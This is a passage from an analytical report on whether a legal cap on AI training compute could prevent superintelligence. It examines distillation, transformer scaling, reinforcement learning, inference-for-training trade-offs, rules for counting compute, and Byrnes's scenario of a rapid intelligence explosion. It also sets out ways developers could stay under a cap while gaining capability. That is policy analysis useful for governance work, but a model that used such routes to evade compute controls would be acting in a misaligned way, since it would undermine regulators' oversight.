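Distillation also works through the training data, by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and it can produce some of the largest savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if BERT's own training isn't counted, but the two models together took 103 per cent of BERT's compute. Published estimates normally count only the compute used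 to train the smaller model, so some of the software progress they measure comes from compute used in earlier runs. Anyone writing a legal cap on training compute must also decide whether to count the larger model. If the law ignores it, a developer can train several models, each up to the limit, and use one to prepare the data for the next.

Nobody has a good measurement of how much of the total improvement comes from better data. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data. Gains in data efficiency accounted for most of the improvement in their main analysis, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Curation alone seems too weak to explain the fastest rates of progress. One research group has claimed a tenfold gain from a carefully filtered dataset, but most older web datasets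 in its comparison differed by no more than a factor of three. Some of the studies that found fast progress also tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

Algorithms may now be contributing more than they did. Millidge describes 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of larger models and more data. He cites several later changes in method, including DeepSeek's redesign of part of the transformer and Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the weights. He also counts the success of reinforcement learning, but partly credits data for it, because pre-training had made models good enough to succeed at some tasks by trial and error, and those successes could then be rewarded.

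The difference matters for a cap because much of the work on data takes little training compute, so a developer at the limit can keep improving its data. This might become less useful as its models pass the best humans, because nobody can write examples of work beyond every expert's ability. Developers would then depend more on tasks where a computer can check an answer that no person could have produced, and such tasks are easier to find in mathematics than in fields like diplomacy.

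Some people expect a shortage of suitable data to hold AI back much sooner, since companies might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines several such obstacles and concludes that they would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

### Gains that appear only at scale

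The other explanation for very fast software progress is that some inventions become more valuable as runs grow. The most important candidate is the change from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, were the leading language models until about 2017. They read text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed record of it. Transformers can look back at all earlier tokens directly, and nearly all leading language models now use them.

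Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same kind of web text. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

log-perplexity − 1.9 = *A* × compute^−*α*

where 1.9 is their estimate of the floor and *α* shows how quickly extra compute helps. They got 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Because the transformer improves faster, its advantage grows with scale. To come within 3.4 of the floor, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To come within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents imply that the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time the transformer's compute increases tenfold.

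They also trained a "retro" transformer without the main refinements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The refinements help by a similar, small factor at every size. Improvements also overlapped. In small runs, combining all the changes they had tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, while multiplying the gains from each change would have predicted 21.7-fold.

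Gundlach's group then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better split of compute between model size and data (Hoffmann's scaling law) | 3.7× |
| All the other changes | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two rows make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. In 2024 Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold over much the same period, but they extrapolated that figure from their yearly rate and never observed a gain that large. Epoch AI's reviewer extended the comparison of LSTMs and transformers further, to 10²³ FLOP, and got a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain also came from the change to transformers and the better split of compute.

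If Gundlach's group is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from the growth of compute. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year with more compute and changes nothing else. Its methods would appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but would show no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer.

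The evidence is thin, however. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and no run exceeded about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Extending the results to 10²² or 10²³ FLOP assumes that the curves continue unchanged for several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as almost 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up transformers but little time learning to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

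The experiments also miss much recent progress because they didn't vary the data, left out post-training and tested nothing invented after 2023. Epoch AI's reviewer notes that models improved in the year before his review even though training compute hardly grew. Better data is a more plausible explanation for this than gains that depend on larger training runs.

### Would a cap slow software progress?

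Supporters of a cap can cite these results in support of it. If many gains appear only as runs grow, stopping that growth should also slow software progress, and the compute requirement would fall more slowly than historical rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that such limits would make some improvements harder to discover, because a method that works well only in large runs can look useless in small ones.

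Josephson (2025) makes a similar argument with his own evidence in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* His team at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. From published research, the team estimated that switching to transformers gives a gain of 10-fold to 50-fold, but only in large runs. An engineer who worked on GPT-4.5 has described the opposite problem, where ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. So developers need large experiments to find out what works.

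How much a cap on training compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms depends on how high the cap is. A cap meant to block only superintelligence would be far above the scale of most experiments. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could test an idea with twice the compute used to train Grok 4, as often as it could afford, because the cap limits each run, not the total. The developer would miss only improvements that show up above 10²⁷ FLOP. Those improvements would be no use to anyone who stays below the limit, so failing to discover them would not make legal runs any safer.

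Algorithmic gains that grow with scale can be dangerous under a high cap on training compute. Switching from LSTMs to transformers was equivalent to using about 8 times more compute in the smallest experiments, and perhaps hundreds of times more at the scale of 2023. If someone discovered an equally important design under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could immediately use it in runs near the limit, where it would help most. A much lower cap would protect better, because the design would help less in the runs that remained legal.

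A limit on compute also gives developers a reason to work harder on efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model while American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson points out that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best in large runs, so it still depended on scale. He expects hardware limits to slow progress but not stop it, and thinks the improvements that work at any size will make compute thresholds harder to set.

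AI systems may eventually do the research themselves. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stayed constant. Each improvement in software would produce better or more numerous automated researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson think it would more likely speed up. They accept that experiments would compete for a fixed amount of compute and that training runs take months, but expect researchers to find ways to reduce the compute and time both require.

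Epoch AI's reviewer is more doubtful, partly because of Gundlach's results. The usual models of such an acceleration leave out the possibility that software progress depends on larger training runs. He still doesn't think this dependence is strong enough to rule out an acceleration, especially if automated researchers could make rapid progress by improving data. A cap on individual training runs would restrain automated researchers less than the fixed stock of chips in Eth and Davidson's scenario, because companies could still buy more chips for experiments and for running them.

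Any slowdown might also come late. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts a lag of perhaps two to three years between slower growth in compute and slower AI progress. If software progress continued at its old pace for that long after a cap took effect, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 9 to 27 at the threefold annual rate, or 100 to 1,000 at the tenfold rate.

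## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

The usual estimates of software progress leave out most of what developers do to a model after pre-training. Epoch AI's reviewer considers this gap especially serious now that the leading models depend so heavily on post-training, but companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. The biggest change came in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers.

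### How developers make a reasoning model

The developer starts with a pre-trained model, often fine-tunes it on worked solutions, and then gives it problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. In a common version, the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

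Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way for 200 steps in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts, some of them thousands of words long.

If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average, so the algorithm learns nothing from that problem. Developers pre-train first because a language model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to reward.

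The finished model can also make good use of more time. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor on the same tests, and a further 10 to 20 times as much with extended thinking switched on.

### Why pre-training compute stopped predicting ability

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year.

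Larger pre-training runs still worked. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months. GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, performed at least as well as the trend predicted. But researchers had found ways to improve a model with less compute.

The savings were large because post-training had been small. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling the post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the pre-training.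 Epoch AI estimates that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match the $202 million model.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, good post-training data was scarce, and competitors were catching up. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs, since the compute used for post-training was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon no longer be small. No reliable public figure exists to test that forecast. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that some developers were still getting large gains without record-sized runs.

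DeepSeek's figures are more open. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. That was about 10²³ FLOP, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues use estimates of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, which imply that R1 added more, up to a third of V3's compute. Rounding could explain part of the difference, and R1 also had other post-training, such as supervised fine-tuning. By either estimate, turning V3 into a reasoning model took much less compute than making V3.

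### What the first reasoning models gained

Epoch AI estimated how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The result was about 9 times on a set of hard science questions. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than their predecessors.

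The estimate is rough. Developers have published compute figures for too few models, the researchers had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on, and they ignored other improvements made at the same time. They also found almost no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks. Models got much better at competition mathematics but hardly any better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. The gains seem largest where a program can check the answer.

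Post-training had produced gains of this size before. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that single techniques, such as letting a model use tools or choosing the best of several answers, often improved performance on the tasks they helped with as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Epoch AI considers the gain from reasoning similar in size but more general.

The institute attributes about half of the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord used Epoch AI's data in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* but attributed most of the gain to longer reasoning. In his example, reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better at any given length of reasoning, but mainly it allowed the model to benefit from reasoning about 30 times as long.

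If the gain also applied to superintelligence, a government that had capped training compute in August 2024 with a tenfold safety margin could have lost the whole margin a month later. Nobody knows whether it applies. Superintelligence would also need abilities that are hard to score, and the evidence for large gains in those abilities is weaker.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues proposed a formula for how ability rises with reinforcement-learning compute, for one model and one set of training problems:

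*s* − *s*₀ = (*m* − *s*₀) / (1 + (*h* / *x*)^*q*)

Here *s* is the share of unseen problems that the model solves after *x* hours of chip time, and *s*₀ is the share it solved at the start. The ceiling *m* is the share it would solve after unlimited training. The model makes half of its possible gain in the first *h* hours, and *q* determines how steeply the curve rises.

The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test the method. In its longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. That prediction covered only a doubling of compute, and the run was small by the standards of leading companies. At about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 100,000 chip-hours come to less than 10²⁴ FLOP. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggests that reinforcement learning made up about half of the model's training compute, which would be hundreds of times more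 than this run used.

The estimated ceiling also depends on details of method. It rose from 52 to 61 per cent when Khatri's group used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. And because *s* is a pass rate on problems like those used in training, it cannot go above 100 per cent. A model that solved all of those problems might still be far from superintelligence.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from short runs. Take two hypothetical models with *q* = 1. One can gain at most 40 points and gets halfway there after 10 hours, and the other can gain at most 80 and gets halfway there after 20. After one hour they have gained 3.6 and 3.8 points, which look the same in practice. After 100 hours they have gained 36 and 67.

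Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this problem with chess. They pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs were too short to show a ceiling, so the researchers fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same amount to the score. A model's log-perplexity after pre-training predicted its later score well, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for models with 20 million parameters.

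The returns to reinforcement learning depend on the model it starts from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, reports that a larger model in Khatri's study overtook a smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A forecaster would need a joint formula for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the chess study fitted one only for small models and a game with fixed rules.

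Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested longer extrapolations at Google DeepMind. They trained agents on two video games and gave them Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, by comparing each pair's results on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, enough for the better agent to beat the weaker one about four times in five. The law held when extrapolated to runs with up to 100 times as much compute.

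In one game, the best model size shrank as compute grew over part of the range. Zheng and colleagues connect this to the way an agent creates its own training data. Its existing skills determine what it experiences, which can delay learning the next skill. They argue that scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement-learning environment. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of their fitted curves for language models varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

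Ord's estimates are the most pessimistic. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 show results on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much. Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. The table gives his exchange rates, with the smaller pre-training figures interpolated:

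| Gain | By pre-training | By longer reasoning | By reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly from o1 to o3 | 2× | 3× | 10× |
| From 20 to 80 per cent on AIME | 20× | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

At first, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute, because it started from almost nothing. Ord gives the example of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute that raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, he thought developers might get one or two more jumps for little extra compute.

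If he is right, reinforcement learning will lower the compute requirement less in future than it did in 2024 and 2025. However, his rates come mostly from a few of OpenAI's charts, and better methods or stronger base models could improve them. AI improved a great deal in 2026, but so did pre-training, judging by OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, so that year's progress doesn't settle whether he was right.

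### Trading training for reasoning time

On OpenAI's chart, a model's score ranged from about 20 to about 80 per cent depending on how much inference compute it used, with its training held fixed. A cap on training compute would not limit inference compute.

Suppose governments cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, and some dangerous task needs a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP that writes 1,000 tokens per answer. At 10¹² FLOP per token, each answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. By Ord's exchange rate, a model trained at the cap could do the same task by reasoning 1,000 times as long. It would write a million tokens and use 10¹⁸ FLOP per answer, which would take one H100 chip about 17 minutes at full speed.

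The legal model would take about 10²⁹ FLOP less to train and about 10¹⁸ FLOP more per answer, so it would use less compute in total for anyone who needs fewer than 100 billion answers. A company serving the public might need that many, but someone trying to design a weapon or a better learning algorithm would need far fewer.

Running a model many times is another way to use inference compute. If one agent makes ten independent attempts and another of equal ability makes one, the odds are ten to one that the first agent makes the best attempt. This is an advantage of exactly 400 points on the Elo scale. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses that figure as a benchmark for how well agents use extra compute. In the games that Zheng's group studied, ten times more training compute added only 224 to 241 points, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

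Extra inference can replace training compute only up to a point. Making ten attempts at a problem helps only if someone can tell which is best. Ord found tests on which performance levels off however long the model reasons, and he thinks longer reasoning gives a model more time, not more intelligence. The estimate that 1,000 times more inference replaces 100 times more training has no experimental support at the level of superintelligence. A government would still have to set its cap low enough that no permitted model could reach superintelligence with any affordable amount of reasoning, and no one can yet calculate how low that is.

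### Does post-training only draw out what is already there?

Some researchers think pre-training still determines most of what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes a model's development as pre-training on a very large dataset, followed by techniques that "elicit the latent capabilities" it acquired. If this is right, a limit on pre-training might be enough, since post-training could not add anything the base model lacked.

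The chess study supports him to some extent, because log-perplexity predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Results from Cheng's group also support him. The group gave its models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. Training had made them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but had made some other solutions less likely.

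Other results, however, suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. On a planning task called BoxNet, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the share of problems one model solved on its first attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. On hard chess puzzles, it helped models find correct moves they had almost never chosen before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. Cheng's group found that 12.7 per cent of one trained model's answers used an approach that the base model did not use in 16 attempts.

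That last result is weak evidence for new abilities. If the base model uses an approach in 1 per cent of its answers, the approach has an 85 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning could make that approach the usual one without adding a new ability. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting the probabilities of existing strategies is enough to explain both the gains and the losses.

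The argument depends on what "latent" means. A language model gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, so in a strict sense GPT-2 can already produce a proof of every theorem. The claim that post-training only elicits existing abilities is therefore testable only if the number of attempts is limited. An ability that appears once in 100 attempts can fairly be called latent, but if it would appear once in 10³⁰, training that makes it routine has in practice created it.

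Reinforcement learning can also produce superhuman ability without any human examples. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned to play board games better than people by playing against itself. Shen and colleagues think this approach is not yet practical for language models with present methods, because there are too many possible answers and random ones almost never earn a reward.

Even if Pachocki is right, a cap on pre-training would be hard to set. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same log-perplexity, and nobody knew from GPT-4o's pre-training how much better o1 would be. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports more generally that models trained with similar compute differ greatly in what they can do after post-training.

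### What counts as training compute

A legal cap also needs a rule for adding up compute. When a single pre-training run accounted for nearly all of it, the choice of rule made little difference. The invented figures below show how much it could matter for a reasoning model:

| Compute used | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the weights | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
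| Reinforcement learning: writing the attempts | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the teacher model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Failed runs and experiments | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |

The widest total is 14 times the narrowest, yet the finished model is the same.

Rollouts, the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning, technically count as inference, but the training requires them. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and learning from it takes about 6. Rollouts therefore add a third to the compute used to adjust the weights if the developer learns from every attempt, and more if the developer discards some. Khatri's recipe, for example, drops problems on which every attempt earned the same score. A rule that ignored rollouts would encourage developers to generate far more attempts and train only on the best.

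Teacher models cause a harder problem, because developers often train models on one another's outputs. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, but Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, which was based on V2.5. To count all the teachers, an inspector would have to trace several generations of models and avoid counting any twice.

Experiments may use the largest share of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. Counting experiments could reverse which of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used more compute, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more to develop overall. But a failed run adds nothing to the finished model's weights, and a rival can learn from the published results without repeating the experiments.

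The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune a model, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

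The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data beforehand doesn't change any parameters, so it seems to fall outside that definition. Inspectors could still control it, because developers would have to hand over all their training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and use only approved techniques.

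The draft treaty generally limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Post-training includes any further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with public weights. Governments can't take back weights that are already public, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent anyone from modifying those models heavily.

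DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, only just above that limit, so a slightly more efficient version would be legal unless the treaty's restrictions on techniques prohibited it. The EU's rule of thumb would not have covered R1-Zero even if another company had done the work, because 3.75 per cent is far less than a third. For a superintelligence-only cap near 10²⁷ FLOP, a post-training limit set at a tenth of the cap, as in the draft, would be 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

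The draft would still let people run existing models, and limiting post-training would not stop them from having those models reason for longer.

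## What a new learning method would do to any estimate

A paradigm change would replace today's main way of building AI with a learning method that scales differently. Forecasters can account for software progress by moving their estimate of the compute requirement along a trend, but that trend would no longer apply after a paradigm change. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both improve a pre-trained language model, so forecasters can express the gain as a multiple of that model's training compute. They could not do this for a method that did not use a language model.

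### A better curve or a different one

Better data or a better training procedure usually shifts a scaling curve without changing its shape much, so a forecaster can divide the old estimate by the efficiency gain. A new method would have its own curve, with a different floor and slope. It might not predict tokens, and then there would be no log-perplexity to plot.

The compute requirement follows whichever available method is cheaper:

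*R*(*t*) = min(*R*₁(*t*), *R*₂(*t*))

Here *R*₁ is the requirement with today's methods and *R*₂ is the requirement with the new method, which is infinite until somebody discovers that method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *R*₁ is 10³⁰ FLOP today and falls tenfold a year. After two years it is 10²⁸. If someone then finds a method with an *R*₂ of 10²³, the requirement immediately drops by another five orders of magnitude. Models trained before the discovery would have looked the same if *R*₂ had been 10³³, so nobody could have predicted the drop by measuring them.

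Most published estimates are for the compute needed with current learning methods. The Direct Approach extends a formula fitted to transformers, and Cotra's neural-network anchors base their data needs on existing networks. A new method would not change the lifetime and evolution totals, because they describe brains, but those totals are only loose guides.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, distinguishes evolutions of the present paradigm from shifts to a new one. Evolutions add to the paradigm, for example by giving models a longer working memory or the ability to keep learning after release. Shifts are more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a first stage of training based on reinforcement learning. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses a broader definition of a paradigm change that also covers test-time search, in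 which a model explores many possible answers before giving one. OpenAI's o1 might qualify under that definition, but forecasters managed to measure it against its predecessor. The transformer is a borderline case. It still learned by predicting tokens, but its scaling curve was steeper, so estimates of training compute based on LSTMs would have been hundreds of times too high at the scale of 2023.

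### Four paths and one forecast

Genewein's group describes four ways AI could go from human level to superintelligence. The paths can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up the others. The last column of the table adds what a cap on training compute would restrict.

| Path | Main uncertainty | What a training cap would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, larger models, more data | how scale turns into ability | the largest runs |
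| New learning methods | nearly everything, including what would hold them back | only methods that need large runs |
| Many cooperating AI agents | how abilities emerge in groups | training of the copied model, not the number of copies |
| AI that improves AI | whether the gains accelerate or fade | each training run, but not the research between runs |

Only the first path has a history that anyone can fit a forecast to. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects.

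They also expect shifts to come mainly when developers reach the limits of present methods. A legal cap would impose such a limit early, and developers trying to save compute would then have reason to replace present methods as well as refine them.

### What twenty watts proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model does. So some efficient way of learning exists, and engineers might discover or copy it.

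The energy figure exaggerates the brain's advantage, because a compute cap is measured in operations, not joules. A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses about 5 megawatt-hours. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, at 27 megawatts for 72 days, used about 47,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 9,000 times as much. But by Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years, and the Llama run took only 40 times that. The remaining factor of more than 200 is the extra energy that chips and data centres use for each operation. Better hardware could remove it without changing the compute requirement.

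The advantage in data is larger, at three to six orders of magnitude according to a commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*. By the commenter's reading of Hoffmann's results, a language model with unlimited weights could learn from about a tenth as much data, which would close only one of those orders of magnitude.

Learning from little data doesn't necessarily take little compute. The brain has on the order of a thousand times as many synapses as GPT-3 has weights, and a learner with a thousand times GPT-3's weights and a thousandth of its training data would take about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did.

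People also disagree about how good the brain's software is. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI doom*, Jacob Cannell attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that the brain runs on badly written code. If so, machines might need much less computation than a person does. Cannell himself thinks the brain uses its energy almost as efficiently as possible. One reader replied that this would be little comfort, since a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Treaty inspectors might have a better chance of finding a machine that large.

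### Byrnes's brain in a basement

The most specific argument for a very low requirement comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends an old scenario in which a small group with few computers builds a superintelligence almost without warning. "Foom" is slang for the sudden leap. His argument has five main premises:

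1. Language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever data, reinforcement learning or supporting software developers add. He points out that people can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help, and expects that language models never will.
2. Some other learning algorithm can do it, because the brain does. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Its design fits in a small genome, yet it went on to invent farming and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.
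3. Training with that algorithm would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.
4. Once the new method does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumed millions.
5. That stage would last two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.

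Byrnes takes GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the model of 2022, so the third premise implies a run of about 2 × 10²² FLOP, near the bottom of the range of lifetime estimates based on Carlsmith's figures. Ten H100 chips at full speed would need 23 days, which roughly fits Byrnes's guess of a couple of weeks. He also suggests that a single gaming card might be enough, given many months. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about six years for 2 × 10²² FLOP, so that guess implies an even smaller run.

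A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would permit runs 50,000 times larger than the one Byrnes describes. Even MIRI's draft treaty would monitor a run as small as his but not ban it. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and he thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where the giant data centres are and what they run.

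The fourth premise depends on a contrast with language models. They learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess. By the time it could do valuable work that language models cannot, it would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Its developers could then add neurons, speed it up and run many copies.

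Yudkowsky argued for a rapid leap in AI capability in a 2008 online debate with Hanson over whether a generally intelligent AI could quickly improve itself. Byrnes thinks self-improvement matters less, because an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already have crossed the important threshold.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, take a less specific position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their warning covers any superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding, so it doesn't depend on whether language models fail or on a figure for training compute. Byrnes's argument depends on his premises, but he says he won't argue for the first and third in the essay, so readers who already believe in language models have little reason to change their minds.

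### If language models never get there

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from sensory data. If he is right, *R*₁ is infinite, so any cap would be below it. But no one would build a superintelligence with present methods even without a cap, so a cap would only stop large runs that posed no danger of superintelligence.

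Genewein and colleagues discuss one possible reason for such a limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Suppose a modern model were trained on as many tokens as today, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Today's models learn their concepts from people, who developed them over centuries of observation and experiment. If models can't form new concepts, they may only ever surpass people in speed and breadth of knowledge.

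The paper calls this a hypothesis and names other weaknesses that might require a new method, such as confident falsehoods and poor judgement of uncertainty. All of these have lessened to some degree with each generation of models. Even if the barrier is real, it might hold individual models at human level without stopping a large group of them from surpassing any human organisation. In that case *R*₁ would be infinite for a single brilliant mind but finite for the million fast experts.

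LeCun's argument does not imply that the successor to language models would need little compute to train. A training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would block a successor that needed 10²⁸ FLOP. If the successor needed only 10²² FLOP, the cap would restrict language models but not their successor.

### The case that present methods suffice

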